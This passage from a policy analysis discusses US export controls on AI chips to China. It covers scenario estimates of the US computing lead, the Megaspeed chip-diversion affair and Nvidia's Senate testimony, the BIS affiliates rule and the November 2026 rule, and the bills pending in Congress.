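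Chinese chipmakers have gained customers but cannot yet supply enough chips. Fedasiuk and Torres expect that in 2026 China's several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines will be able to print millions of dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips, for high-end processors. Their estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with Feith's, because they count what the machines could print, while he measures finished computing power against a much stronger Nvidia chip. Both estimates suggest that equipment controls will strongly affect whether the critics' prediction comes true.

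In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies would rent American chips through large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling, restrict renting and withdraw the H200 licences.

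| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are entirely right, strict controls would make Chinese production grow quickly and a transactional policy would keep it slow. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it would be much larger under strict enforcement than under a transactional policy. These scenarios are not forecasts, and they leave out Nvidia's lost revenue and any Chinese retaliation. They still suggest that faster Chinese production alone would not show that controls backfire.

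The value of the earlier lead depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage before self-improving systems arrive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI's development. If Huang is right, the lead in 2030 may matter as much as the lead in 2027.

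Renting also avoids one of Scissors's objections to sales, because a Chinese company that rents computing power has no chip to take apart. An American provider can cut off the company's access, but the company can still train a powerful model before that happens and keep it.

### Diverted chips

Both policies require Washington to know who is using the chips. In April 2026, FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* cited a recent Justice Department indictment involving more than $2.5 billion of diverted Nvidia servers. The reports about Megaspeed in November 2026 did more damage to the administration because they also raised questions about how the Commerce Department had handled the case.

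Three weeks after the October 2023 rule extended chip licensing requirements to Chinese companies abroad, a newly formed Singapore entity took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it secured Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts this history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times.

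Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because, as McGuire explains, the controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

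Huang resigned in November 2026 at the request of Nvidia's board, but he was chief executive again when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. He also said he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he could not be held accountable for where his customers resold them. He did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire concluded that the government had relied too much on private companies to enforce its rules.

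Megaspeed is better evidence for Scissors's case against Nvidia than the A800 was, because selling the A800 was legal. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, its suppliers needed licences. But Scissors's charge that Nvidia "evaded" the controls depends on whether Nvidia knew, and investigators have yet to determine that.

The reports also support his older complaint that Commerce puts exporters first. According to Rhodium Group's account of them, the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. It also delayed an Entity List designation for months, although Bessent and others pressed for one. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November, after the affair became public.

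### The affiliates rule

BIS had already tried to make it harder for companies on the Entity List to buy through other firms. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Such a rule would have automatically covered Inspur's subsidiaries, which BIS took two years to restrict.

In early November 2025 the administration suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. It is unclear whether the administration has extended the suspension. The suspension fits the pattern of concessions that Scissors and Cooper described in December 2025.

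However, the rule might not have stopped Megaspeed. BIS would have had to show that a listed company owned at least half of Megaspeed, whose owner on paper was in Singapore. The rule also might not have stopped sales to Aivres within the United States, since a domestic sale is not ordinarily an export.

### The November 2026 rule and Congress

On 16 November 2026 the administration closed some of these gaps. BIS now requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. It also prohibits Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy. Previously they could use such chips in overseas data centres, because nothing physical crossed the Chinese border. The rule also tightens restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker,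 or Samsung. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to Rhodium Group, which suggests that others in the administration did not want to leave it to Commerce.

A week later, Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". The reported pause in the Megaspeed investigation supports the claim that Washington did this knowingly in at least one case. The new rule makes the accusation less fair to the administration as a whole, though sales to Chinese firms inside the United States were still a gap when McGuire wrote in December.

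Scissors had also discussed the affair on CNBC earlier in November. Democrats had won the midterm elections on 3 November, and in *Last Chance for Republicans on China* Scissors called for legislation before the new Congress arrived. He warned that Republicans would otherwise have almost nothing to show for two years in control of the government. The deadline matters more to his argument about the party than to export policy, since leading Democrats also want stricter controls. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, had condemned the 15% arrangement as firmly as Scissors did.

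AEI's summaries of the two articles call for congressional action but do not name a bill or a particular loophole. In other remarks, Scissors has cited the Emirates, unpunished technology transfer and licences for companies on the Entity List as gaps.

McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. That would prevent the president from relaxing them in trade talks, the kind of concession Scissors and Cooper criticised. But by McGuire's account, it would not reverse the decision to allow H200 sales. Lawfare describes the dispute over the bill as partly a struggle between Congress and the president over control of export policy.

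Another of the measures, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China, much as Fedasiuk and Torres proposed. It would answer the critics' best argument better than a ban on chip sales would, because China needs those machines to make replacements for Nvidia's chips. But even with bans on both lithography machines and Blackwell sales, catching a shell company that smuggles chips through Singapore would still depend on inspections and penalties, which Scissors has long said are too weak.
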